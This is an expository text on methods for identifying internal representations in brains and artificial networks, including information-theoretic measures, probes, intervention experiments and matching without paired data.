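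Even in mice, movement is unlikely to explain strong tuning to a stimulus shown in random order. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* found that the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex depends mainly on the stimulus, although its model of stimulus, behaviour and internal brain dynamics explained only 27% of their variability. Movement is more likely to explain weak signals spread across many regions, especially when those signals depend on the animal's own choices.

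### Too few trials

Estimates of mutual information are usually too high when there are few trials. If a neuron is unrelated to the stimulus, the true value is zero. The estimate can't fall below zero, so chance differences in the counts can only raise it.

Suppose a neuron fires at random on half of all trials, and the robot sees two red cubes and two blue ones. In one experiment out of eight, the neuron fires for both cubes of one colour and neither of the other, so the formula gives one bit. In half of the experiments it gives 0.31 bits, and in the rest it gives zero. The average is 0.28 bits, the same as the true value for the neuron that preferred red cubes.

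With more trials, the average error for an unrelated neuron is approximately:

bias ≈ (S − 1) × (R − 1) / (2 × N × ln 2)

Here S is the number of different stimuli, R the number of different responses and N the number of trials. With eight stimuli, ten possible spike counts and 100 trials, the bias is about 0.45 bits. With 1,000 trials it falls to 0.045 bits. Gamez compared pairs of neurons that could only fire or stay silent, over about 10,000 steps, so the bias was only around 0.00007 bits, far below his cut-off of 0.1.

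In 1996, Panzeri and Treves published a correction that estimates the bias from the data and subtracts it. This requires estimating how many different responses each stimulus can produce, which is hard because a short recording won't include them all. The problem gets much worse with several neurons at once. Ten neurons that each fire or stay silent have 1,024 joint patterns, and keeping the uncorrected bias below 0.05 bits with eight stimuli would take about 100,000 trials. For recordings of several neurons, researchers usually train a decoder instead.

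### Decoders that do the work themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned a task for itself instead of reading the answer from the network. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise which label goes with which word.

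Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. For the first of ELMo's two main layers, the results were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

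Pimentel and colleagues (2020) disagreed with this approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that an observer who wants to measure how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one will underestimate it. They also pointed out that a network's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does.

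Both sides have a point, but they want to measure different things. Someone who wants the mutual information, as Gamez did, should use a powerful probe and accept that the raw text would score at least as well. A simple probe and a control task are necessary for finding out whether the network has put the information into a form that a simple calculation can use.

### Networks that have learned nothing

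Researchers can also apply the same analysis to a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on untrained networks did strikingly well at grammatical tasks when the probes had plenty of training data, but not when they had less. A high score on a trained network may therefore have little to do with the network's training.

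The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, using both trained models and models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions fitted other texts. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar.

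Even a random network turns each token into a distinctive pattern of activations. A sparse autoencoder can pick out the pattern for a particular word, and a language model can describe it accurately. The text causes that pattern, so the pattern counts as representational under Gamez's broad definition. But an observer can't tell what a network has learned from accurate descriptions alone.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline. They also suggest measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature that follows one token is easy to find in a random network. A feature that responds to the same idea expressed in many different words would be better evidence of learning.

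### A processor whose workings are known

Neuroscientists can't easily tell when a method has failed, because nobody knows the right account of the brain to check its results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the transistors as neurons, the games as behaviours, and each switch from off to on as a spike.

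"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" measured tuning by plotting how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors strongly preferred particular brightness levels. If they had been neurons, researchers might have claimed that they represent brightness.

That label would be wrong, or at least unhelpful. The transistors carry out general operations, such as adding numbers and moving data, and they affect the screen only through long sequences of instructions. Jonas and Kording suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of a game. A new stage changes both the picture and the instructions that the processor runs, so a transistor's activity can correlate with brightness even if it has no particular role in setting it. The researchers also used the pictures as the games produced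 them and did not vary brightness independently of everything else.

Disabling the transistors one at a time also gave misleading results. Some were essential to only one of the games, but that does not make any of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Such a transistor may be part of a general-purpose adding circuit that the other games did not need.

Defenders of the methods reply that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers gave its transistors exact functions, and a single failure can stop the whole chip. Brains spread processing over many noisy neurons with similar responses, which may make tuning curves more informative. Defenders can also object to the experiment, since three fixed games are a much weaker test than a large set of randomised stimuli.

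Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors differ, but argue that this doesn't excuse the methods' failure. The complaint about the stimuli is more convincing, because randomising them would remove the link between brightness and the stage of the game. But randomising them wouldn't show the observer that a transistor belongs to an adder. Small transformers trained on artificial processes such as Mess3 may be a fairer test than the chip, because they learn their own representations and the observer still knows what an ideal predictor has to track.

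### Representations that change

A correct match may not stay correct. Gamez advised observers to repeat their tests at intervals if the system learns, and neuroscientists have since found that responses to the same stimulus can change over days or weeks, which they call representational drift. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to identify smells from the activity of neurons in mice. After 32 days, its accuracy on the same neurons was close to chance. If a system drifted this quickly, the early results of the 113-day test of every combination of ten features would be out of date well before the test ended.

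Some apparent drift comes from changes in behaviour. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) reanalysed recordings from mice that had watched the same 30-second film repeatedly in two blocks, more than an hour apart. Activity in the visual cortex was less similar between the blocks than within them, as expected with drift. But activity stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour barely changed, and differed most between blocks in those whose average pupil size changed most.

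In these recordings, the passage of time mattered less than the animal's state. The relationship was weaker in a second set of recordings, perhaps because longer blocks gave the mice more time to change their behaviour within each one. An hour or so is much shorter than the month in the smell experiment, so behaviour may explain less of the drift over weeks.

An observer who retests a brain should therefore record pupil size and running each time, and compare periods when both measures had similar values. With an artificial network, the observer can freeze the weights, as Gamez suggested, and the matches will hold until someone trains the network again.

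## Testing whether a state carries input through to output

An internal state can hold complete information about both the stimulus and the choice without passing anything from one to the other. Suppose a robot sees a red cube on half of all trials and a blue cube on the other half, and a circuit that ignores the cube turns the robot's eye left or right at random. Some neurons receive signals from both the camera and this circuit, so their state records the colour and the direction together:

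| Cube | Random signal | State of the neurons | Eye turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | (red, left) | Left |
| Red | Right | (red, right) | Right |
| Blue | Left | (blue, left) | Left |
| Blue | Right | (blue, right) | Right |

All four rows are equally common. The stimulus S and the random signal N are independent, the state R is the pair (S, N), and the choice C equals N. The state therefore holds one bit about the cube's colour and one bit about the turn, but the colour does not affect which way the eye turns. An observer who compared the neurons first with the input and then with the output would find a perfect match both times, and could easily conclude that the neurons turn colour into movement.

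deCharms and Zador's condition, a statistical relation to both input and output, would let these neurons through. To rule them out, the observer has to analyse the stimulus, the state and the choice together.

### Intersection information

In *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) point out that researchers have mostly studied how neurons encode stimuli and how they inform choices as separate problems. Panzeri and colleagues proposed reserving the term "neural code" for activity that carries sensory information the animal uses. Their first measure used a decoder to guess the stimulus from a neuron's activity on each trial. If the animal answers correctly more often when the decoder is right, the neuron's information probably matters for the answer. But the result depends on the choice of decoder, and the brain may decode the neuron's activity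 differently.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, replaced this with a measure in bits that needs no decoder. They call it intersection information:

intersection information = min{ SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C}) }

SI stands for shared information. The first term is the information about the choice that an observer could get from either the stimulus or the state. The second is the information about the stimulus that an observer could get from either the state or the choice. The first term is calculated like this:

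SI(C:{S;R}) = max over q of [ I(S;R) − I(S;R|C) ]

The maximum is taken over every joint distribution q that preserves the observed relationships between stimulus and choice and between state and choice. The second term has the same form, with S and C swapped.

The formula needs both terms because two unrelated things can share information about a third. Suppose the robot's eye moves only if the cube is red and an unrelated internal signal is on, which it is half the time. The cube's color and the signal each provide 0.31 bits about whether the eye will move, and the first term counts all of it as shared. The second term is zero because the signal is unrelated to the cube. The smaller of the two terms is therefore zero, which is correct because the signal carries no information from the cube to the eye.

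Intersection information can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. In the opening example, the stimulus and the choice share no information, so the intersection information is zero. It can also be zero when each pair of variables shares information. Suppose the cube's position sets the direction of the eye's turn and a random signal sets its speed. Neurons that record the cube's colour and the turn's speed share information with both the stimulus and the movement, but they carry no information from the stimulus to the movement.

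Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The rats used their whiskers to tell textures apart, and were right 76.9% of the time. The researchers compared two features of the same spikes. One was the firing rate, which counts every spike equally. The other was spike timing, which gives each spike a weight that depends on when it occurs. The weights averaged zero, so that this feature held no information about the rate. In thousandths of a bit, the average results per neuron were:

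| | Spike timing | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the texture | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Information about the choice | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| Intersection information | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Timing and rate carry about the same amount of information about the texture. Timing carries far more information about the choice than rate does, although over half of it is unrelated to the texture. Intersection information is about 80% of the texture information for timing and about 30% for rate, and Pica and colleagues conclude that the rats' choices depend more on timing.

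The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spikes and choices both follow the texture, so they correlate even if the spikes have no effect on the choice. Imagine a weakly informative neuron with no axon, and assume that the rat has to distinguish two equally common textures and gets both wrong equally often. If a is the rat's accuracy, the neuron's intersection information is approximately:

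(2a − 1)² × its information about the texture

At 76.9% accuracy, this comes to 29% of the texture information. The result for firing rate is therefore about what neurons that only track the texture would produce. The 80% for timing is well above that. By the same formula, every neuron would score 100% if the animal never made a mistake, so the measure depends on errors. The rats' task was hard enough to produce them in every session.

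The measure can also compare brain areas. In a second experiment, mice turned left or right in a virtual-reality maze to report where a sound came from. Neurons in the auditory cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement, carried similar amounts of information about the sound's location. Intersection information was 24% of that information in the auditory cortex and 73% in the parietal cortex, as expected if the parietal cortex helps turn the sound into a choice.

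In *MINT*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) found a much higher figure, about 90% for single neurons, in the auditory cortex of mice telling tones apart. The tasks differed, and the researchers analysed groups of neurons selected for carrying task-relevant information, which probably raised the figure. They also estimated that accounting for the mice's accuracy would take about 23 neurons based on stimulus information, but about 34 based on intersection information. Both numbers are extrapolations, because each group contained only 20 neurons.

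A high score doesn't establish that a neuron helps cause the choice, because its noise may be correlated with the noise of other neurons that do. Choice probability has the same problem. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two cases, and recommend combining it with experiments that change the neurons' activity.

### The wiring of Gamez's robot

An artificial network is a good place to try out methods for detecting causal influence, because an observer can check the results against its wiring. Gamez designed his robot's network to turn the eye towards red things and away from blue ones. It has ten layers, and seven of them matter most here:

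| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vision Input | Receives the camera image, with red and blue in separate halves |
| Red Sensorimotor, Blue Sensorimotor | Receive the red and blue halves of the image |
| Emotion | Red switches it on and blue switches it off |
| Inhibition | Blocks both Vision Input and the eye's movement, unless Emotion is active |
| Motor Cortex | Picks eye positions at random and holds each one for a while |
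| Motor Integration | Has one neuron for each combination of pan and tilt, and passes the chosen position on towards the eye muscles |

Motor Integration also sends a copy of each command to the two sensorimotor layers, with a delay of 11 time steps. During training, these layers use the copies to learn which colour each eye position brings into view. Once the network has learned this, a blue cube makes it disconnect the eye and try out positions internally until it finds one it associates with red, and then the eye moves.

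Gamez tested the design five times by running the network for 100,000 time steps without Emotion and Inhibition, training it, and running it again with them connected. The blue half of Vision Input was much less active when the whole circuit was working. Colour therefore affects the robot's movements, and a good method should be able to find the route from colour to movement.

### Backtracing and Granger causality

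Gamez lists three methods that researchers have used to find connections in artificial systems. One is backtracing, which Krichmar and colleagues developed in 2005. The observer starts from one neuron at one moment, lists the neurons connected to it that were active one step earlier, and repeats this for each of those neurons until reaching the input neurons. Since the observer knows what the input neurons respond to, they can then link the starting neuron to a stimulus. For example, a neuron that fired at step 10 might lead back to two neurons at step 9, five at step 8, and a patch of red-sensitive input neurons at step 7.

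For backtracing, the observer needs a complete record of the network's connections and spikes, which is rarely available for a brain. Gamez considered the method for his robot but rejected it because the network's loops and delays would have made the trails extremely complicated.

It would probably have missed the effect of colour as well, because backtracing follows only neurons that fired, and red allows the eye to move by silencing Inhibition. An observer who started from a command to the eye muscles would trace activity back through Motor Integration to Motor Cortex and end at random noise, without reaching the camera.

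Granger causality is a method based on prediction, which Seth used in 2007 to link a system's input to changes in its internal states. The observer first predicts a neuron's activity y from its own past, then adds the past of the input x and checks whether the prediction improves:

y(t) = Σ aₖ y(t−k) + error 1

y(t) = Σ aₖ y(t−k) + Σ bₖ x(t−k) + error 2

A common measure of the improvement is:

G = ln( variance of error 1 / variance of error 2 )

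G is zero if adding the input doesn't reduce the variance of the error, and 0.29 if it reduces the variance from 4 to 3. Including the neuron's own past partly guards against slow drift, because a neuron that changes slowly is already easy to predict from its own activity.

The method shows less than its name implies, because a hidden common cause that reaches the input first would also improve the prediction. Gamez objected on more practical grounds, since he would have had to convert his network's spikes into average firing rates.

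Transfer entropy, which he suggests for future work, applies the same idea in bits and doesn't assume a linear relationship. Neither measure indicates what the transmitted information is about. Lorenz and colleagues show why this matters by simulating four brain areas. Areas 3 and 4 both carry information about a stimulus, and area 3 sends signals to area 4. Area 4 receives its stimulus information separately, from outside, but an observer could wrongly conclude that it came from area 3. Transfer entropy correctly detected the signals from area 3 to area 4, and a second measure, feature-specific information transfer, correctly showed that those signals were unrelated to the stimulus.

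### Breaking the loop with noise

The robot's movements help determine what its camera picks up next, so neurons in Motor Cortex can correlate with the picture even though they receive no connections from other layers.

Suppose the red cube is on the right and the blue cube is on the left. A motor neuron points the eye right on the next step when it is active and left when it is inactive. If the neuron stays in the same state from one step to the next 90% of the time, its current state will match the current picture 90% of the time. The two then share 0.53 bits of information, and an observer who didn't know the wiring would probably classify the neuron as a colour detector.

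The loop also affects which stimuli the observer sees. If a robot avoids blue, the observer gets few examples of how the robot's neurons respond to blue.

Injecting noise solves both problems. If the observer makes the neurons in Vision Input fire at random, the input no longer depends on where the eye is pointing, and the motor neuron shares no information with the input. Gamez used noise to map the whole network, but it is at least as useful for breaking the loop between eye movement and visual input.

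He based his procedure on a method that Tononi and Sporns published in 2003 for measuring how strongly the parts of a network influence one another. The observer divides the neurons into two groups, A and B, replaces the activity of A with independent noise, and removes every connection into A. The influence of A on B is then:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a group's activity. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and B. Because B can no longer affect A, and nothing else drives both, the formula now measures an effective connection.

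In Gamez's version, A is a layer whose meaning is already known, such as Vision Input. He labeled the layer and gave the same label to any internal neuron whose mutual information with one of the layer's neurons passed his 0.1-bit threshold.

His noise made only 20% of the layer's neurons fire at each step, so two neurons in his test could share at most 0.72 bits of information. The maximum entropy that Tononi and Sporns call for would require each neuron to fire half the time, which would raise the limit to 1 bit.

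### What the noise revealed

Gamez ran the procedure twice, first with noise in Vision Input and then with noise in Motor Integration. In the first run, the sensorimotor layers shared close to the maximum information with Vision Input, but Inhibition, Emotion and the layer that drives the eye muscles shared none above the threshold. The method therefore found only the start of the route from colour to movement.

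Emotion's internal feedback may explain some of this, but the wiring suggests another reason. Inhibition and Motor Cortex both need noise to start firing, and Gamez had switched it off. Without noise, there were probably no movement commands for Inhibition to block and no activity in Inhibition for Emotion to suppress, and a neuron that never fires shares zero bits of information with any other. Switching off the noise made the remaining connections easier to interpret as causal, but it probably also disabled the mechanism through which colour affects movement.

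For the second run, Gamez couldn't use the layer that drives the eye muscles, because it sends no signals to the rest of the network and noise there would not have spread. He used Motor Integration instead and labelled it "Proprioception / motor output" (proprioception is the sense of where the body is). The network receives no signals from the robot's joints or muscles, but the commands in Motor Integration predict where the eye will be a few steps later, so he counted them as both proprioception and motor output.

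The layers for pan and tilt matched Motor Integration best at a delay of one step, and the match was again near the maximum. The sensorimotor layers matched it best at 12 steps, which is the 11-step delay plus one step to process the spike. The layer that drives the muscles averaged 0.01 bits, because only 10 of its 675 neurons control the eye.

Gamez cites this agreement with the wiring as evidence that the method detects causal influence. The argument is slightly circular, since he chose 20% noise and 10,000 time steps partly because they gave results that matched the wiring. The delays are more convincing evidence, because it isn't obvious how the noise level could produce a peak at exactly 12 steps.

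The two runs show that the neurons in Red Sensorimotor have causal connections with both the camera and the eye's movements. But both connections lead into the layer, as they do for the neurons in the opening example that record colour and direction. The layer does influence the eye through Emotion, but neither run shows this. An observer who finds two effective connections therefore also has to show that one of them leads from the state to the output.

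Gamez expected that more complex systems would need a subtler approach. For instance, random noise almost never forms a face, so a neuron that responds only to faces might never fire during the test. An observer who wants to test a particular state can avoid this problem by changing that state directly and watching what the system does.

### Stimulating and silencing brain areas

Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran such a test in 1990 on monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Neighbouring neurons in area MT tend to respond most strongly to similar directions, so a weak current from an electrode can activate a whole cluster tuned to roughly the same direction. They applied the current on randomly selected trials and still rewarded the monkeys for reporting how the dots had really moved. The current biased the monkeys' judgements towards the direction to which the stimulated neurons were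 tuned.

Shared noise and feedback from the decision can't explain this result, because the researchers decided at random when to apply the current. The result therefore shows that activity in MT can influence the choice, which the average choice probability of 0.55 could not show. The current makes many neurons fire together in a way they may never do naturally, so the experiment can't show how much each neuron normally contributes. But a current that only disrupted processing would have made the monkeys less accurate, without pushing their answers in the direction the neurons' tuning predicted.

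The opposite test is to silence neurons and see whether performance suffers. In 2016, Katz and colleagues compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in monkeys doing a similar task. Activity in LIP correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices and seemed to build up as evidence accumulated, while activity in MT correlated only weakly. Based on these correlations, one would have expected LIP to matter more.

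Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence each area temporarily. Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those judgements. Silencing LIP did change where the monkeys looked in another task that let them choose freely between targets, so the drug was working there.

One reply is that LIP normally contributes to these decisions, but other areas can take over when it fails. Jeurissen and colleagues found evidence for this in 2022, when they silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. The monkeys' choices became clearly biased at first, but the bias faded within a session, while LIP was still inactive. It also faded more gradually over successive sessions.

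The result makes it risky to conclude that an area is unused just because an animal manages without it. But the correlations are still not a reliable guide to an area's role, because animals managed less well without the area whose activity was more weakly linked to the choice. The recordings alone could not have shown this.

### Editing the states of artificial networks

In an artificial network, an observer can change one state, leave everything else alone, and run the same input again. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using a small transformer they had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's input was a list of moves, with no representation of the board. Even so, nonlinear probes could classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations, with an error rate below 2%.

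A nonlinear probe might have reconstructed the board from the moves by itself, so the researchers tested whether the network used the board information. Partway through a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish its computation and checked its predicted moves. The predictions largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with more than 2.5 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game, so the network wasn't just recalling a similar position from training.

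The intervention supported the claim that the network tracks the board, but the disc labels needed correcting. Linear probes had done badly at identifying discs as black or white. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction is more useful because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Editing the activations along these probes' directions also changed the predicted moves.

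In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced and edited states in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

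One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model produced "Sacramento".

This experiment tests the whole path from input to output. The Texas features activate on a prompt that never names Texas, and replacing them changes the answer as expected from their label. If the features had only been correlated with the answer, as the colour is with the turn in the opening example, the answer would have remained "Austin" after the replacement.

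The researchers say their traces gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The traces also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, so they miss part of the path from input to output. Forcing a feature to be active can also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, a concern that also applies to electrical stimulation in MT.

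Networks can compensate for damage too, even though their weights don't change between tests. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss within the same run. So if deleting a state barely changes the output, the network may still have been using it.

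## Why identification is easiest during active processing

Nearly every method so far relies on recordings of a system that is handling a stimulus. Gamez's argument that this is the easiest time to identify its representations takes up one paragraph of his thesis, and leaves some of the premises unstated. In full, it goes like this:

1. To identify an internal state, an observer has to pair it with something they can describe independently of that state.
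2. While the system is handling a stimulus, the incoming and outgoing data supply such descriptions at every moment.
3. The observer can also choose the input, vary it and repeat it.
4. Once the stimulus has gone, only a report from the system can supply the description.

Gamez states the premise about incoming and outgoing data in nearly the same words. He never states the premise about pairing, but his procedure depends on it. His procedure also includes choosing and varying the input, though he doesn't give this as a reason why identification is easiest during active processing. The last premise is stronger than his claim, which is only that states nobody has already classified are difficult to identify without a report.

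### What a pairing is worth

Suppose a robot has ten neurons, and each fires for a different one of ten stimuli. An observer has a list of the neurons and a list of the stimuli, but no record of which neuron fired for which stimulus. The first neuron could go with any of the ten stimuli, the second with any of the remaining nine, and so on, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 possible matchings. With that record, the observer could narrow them to one.

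If the observer can choose the stimuli, they can get that record quickly. Showing the stimuli one at a time takes nine trials, because the tenth pair follows by elimination. If the robot can see several stimuli at once without their effects interfering, four well-chosen sets are enough, because four yes-or-no responses distinguish 16 possibilities. An observer who can't control the input must wait for each stimulus to appear. A stimulus that is present 1% of the time takes 100 moments to appear, on average.

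An observer without any pairs may still be able to narrow down the possible matchings. Suppose the ten stimuli are one object at ten evenly spaced positions in a circle around the robot. As the object moves around the circle, the neurons fire in a fixed, repeating order, which the observer can get from the neurons alone. If they also know that the stimuli form a ring, they only need to decide which neuron goes with the first position and which direction the order runs, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20 matchings.

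The order of firing narrows the possible matchings from 3,628,800 to 20. This reduces the information the observer still needs from 21.8 bits to 4.3, or by about four-fifths. One known pair would cut the 20 matchings to two, and a second would identify the correct one unless its position is directly opposite the first.

### Recovering position and direction from neural activity alone

Real neurons can have this kind of structure. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, imaged the hippocampus of four mice that ran back and forth along a straight track for water at both ends. They represented the activity of all recorded neurons at each moment as a point, and used an algorithm that places moments with similar activity close together. The points formed a few dense clusters, and the activity moved between them in a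 repeating cycle. It passed through one cluster twice in each cycle, and on closer inspection that cluster consisted of two separate groups.

The researchers then compared the clusters with the mice's behavior. The two groups corresponded to running left and running right, and the other clusters corresponded to drinking or turning at one particular end of the track.

To find the shape of the activity during a run, Rubin and colleagues treated the activity at each moment as a point and counted how many points lay within a given distance of one another. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a surface. The counts grew as they would on a line, and the line had no gaps or loops. They could accurately reconstruct the mouse's position from where each point fell along the line, but they needed the measured position to tell which end of the line matched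 the left end of the track.

They also analysed published recordings from two brain regions whose neurons fire according to the direction of the animal's head. The activity formed a ring, and position on the ring matched head direction once the researchers had chosen the ring's rotation and reflection. This ambiguity in rotation and reflection also left 20 matchings in the robot example.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also recovered the ring in 2019, but they used recordings from the same earlier experiment, so the two results are not fully independent. They found that equal distances along the ring corresponded to equal turns of the head. This makes a turn easy to measure, but the shape of a perfectly even ring doesn't show which point corresponds to north.

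The ring was also present during REM sleep. Using only the sleep data, Rubin and colleagues worked out how each neuron's firing depended on position around the ring, then used this to decode head direction in the awake mice, again up to rotation and reflection. Mice don't give reports, so this is a good counterexample to the premise that only a report can help once the stimulus has gone. But a ring alone could equally represent the time of day or the hue of a light. The researchers knew that these regions track head direction, and they needed waking behaviour to check the decoded directions.

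A brain region without a well-established label is a harder test. In three other mice on the same kind of track, Rubin and colleagues recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in several kinds of higher cognition. The activity went through the same states at both ends, so one full lap produced two cycles. During each run, in either direction, the activity tracked the mouse's distance from the end it had just left. This variable, which they call trajectory phase, explained 67% of the variance in activity, compared with 48% for time and 40% for speed and acceleration together.

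The researchers found trajectory phase from the structure of the activity. Nobody had been looking for it, and an observer checking a list of familiar features could easily have missed it. The researchers still needed the mouse's measured position to identify it, which supports the premise that identification requires pairing internal activity with external measurements.

However, the pairing can come from another animal. Because the structures were similar across mice, Rubin and colleagues could match a state in one mouse to the corresponding state in a second, then use the second mouse's position when it was in that state as the first mouse's decoded position. They caution that this may fail for more complex tasks, where individuals might use different strategies.

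### Matching without pairs when the structure is uneven

A ring or a line is hard to label because it is symmetrical. If some stimuli or movements are more common than others, an observer can use the frequencies, as code-breakers do with letters. Dyer, Kording and colleagues (2017) did this with several hundred neurons related to arm movement, recorded in macaques. Their algorithm searches for a decoder whose output looks like typical movements. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

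D = Σ p(x) × log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p(x) is how often the decoder outputs movement x, and q(x) is how often that movement normally occurs. Suppose a monkey reaches right 50% of the time, up 30% and left 20%. A decoder that always gets the direction right has a divergence of zero. A decoder that swaps left and right would output "left" 50% of the time and "right" 20%, which gives a divergence of 0.40 bits, so the observer can reject it without having seen any movements. If the three directions were equally common, both decoders would have a divergence of zero.

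Dyer and colleagues report that their method matched an ordinary decoder trained on paired data in some conditions and outperformed it in others. This complicates the claim that paired data always make identification easier, although a method that already uses information about typical movements has an advantage when pairs are scarce. In the university's press article *Researchers use WWII code-breaking techniques to interpret brain data* (2017), Kording calls the study a proof of concept and says the search is hard to scale up. He likens ordinary decoder training to a "known plaintext attack", in which the code-breaker has both the coded and the original message.

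The method needs outside knowledge of how monkeys typically move. The researchers also used recordings made while the monkeys were reaching for targets, so they still relied on active processing even though they did not use the pairs.

When there are many items with uneven relations between them, the structure may leave only one plausible matching. For example, suppose an observer rates how different three things are: 2 for a cat and a dog, 5 for a cat and a truck, and 6 for a dog and a truck. Three internal states P, Q and R differ by 6 for P and Q, 5 for P and R, and 2 for Q and R. Of the six possible matchings, only one preserves all the distances: P is the truck, Q is the dog and R is the cat. With more items, the task is to find the matching π that minimises:

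Σ [ D(i,j) − E(π(i),π(j)) ]²

D(i,j) is the distance between states i and j, and E is the distance between the things assigned to them. Finding the assignment that best matches these distances is a quadratic assignment problem, and solving it exactly becomes very slow as the number of items grows.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used this method to match the internal states of vision models with those of language models, without using any information about which picture went with which text. They found matches for many sets of items. They also developed a way to choose sets that were likely to work, so their successes don't show that an arbitrary set of pictures could be matched. The method also assumes that items with similar internal states in one model have similar internal states in the other.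 If they don't, the best-fitting match may be completely wrong.

Text alone seems to be easier. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Models use such different formats that their embeddings usually can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' formats on a set of embeddings from each, usually a million per set. The two sets came from different texts.

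The translator had to meet several requirements in training. A second network shouldn't be able to distinguish translated embeddings from the target model's real ones. Translating an embedding into the other format and back should return roughly the original, and the similarities between embeddings should fit those in the target model. In a test on one pair of models, dropping either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced the translator's accuracy to about zero.

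Jha and colleagues then translated one model's embedding of a text and checked whether the closest of 8,192 embeddings from the other model belonged to the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts in 14 pairings of models built on different base networks. In six other pairings, the models shared a type of base network, and the original embeddings matched the right text at least 99% of the time without translation, so those pairings are only a weak test of the translator.

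The method has clear limits:

| Test | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Texts like those in training, different base networks | 82–100% |
| Medical records, different base networks | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |
| One pairing, with 50,000 embeddings from the source model | 81% |
| The same pairing, with 10,000 | 1% |

Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. An observer who really had no pairs would need another way to recognise the best result.

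The translations preserve some of the meaning as well as the geometry. Jha and colleagues used an existing tool to turn translated embeddings of 50 company emails back into text. For the best pairings, a language model classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original email.

The observer has considerable outside knowledge here. Jha and colleagues assume that the observer knows the hidden documents are text and which language they are in. More importantly, the observer can run any text through the second model, which gives them an unlimited supply of pairs for that model. The translator then carries the labels from the second model over to the first. Rubin and colleagues did much the same when they used one mouse's behaviour to label another mouse's neurons.

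### Predicting responses from wiring

An observer may know how a system is connected without having recorded its activity. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system, connected as in the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map lacks some details a simulation needs, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, so they assumed that the circuit's task is to detect motion and trained the network to detect it in video.

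The network then predicted which cell types respond to light getting brighter, which to light getting darker, and which to particular directions of motion. The predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though the researchers hadn't trained the network on any recordings of neural activity.

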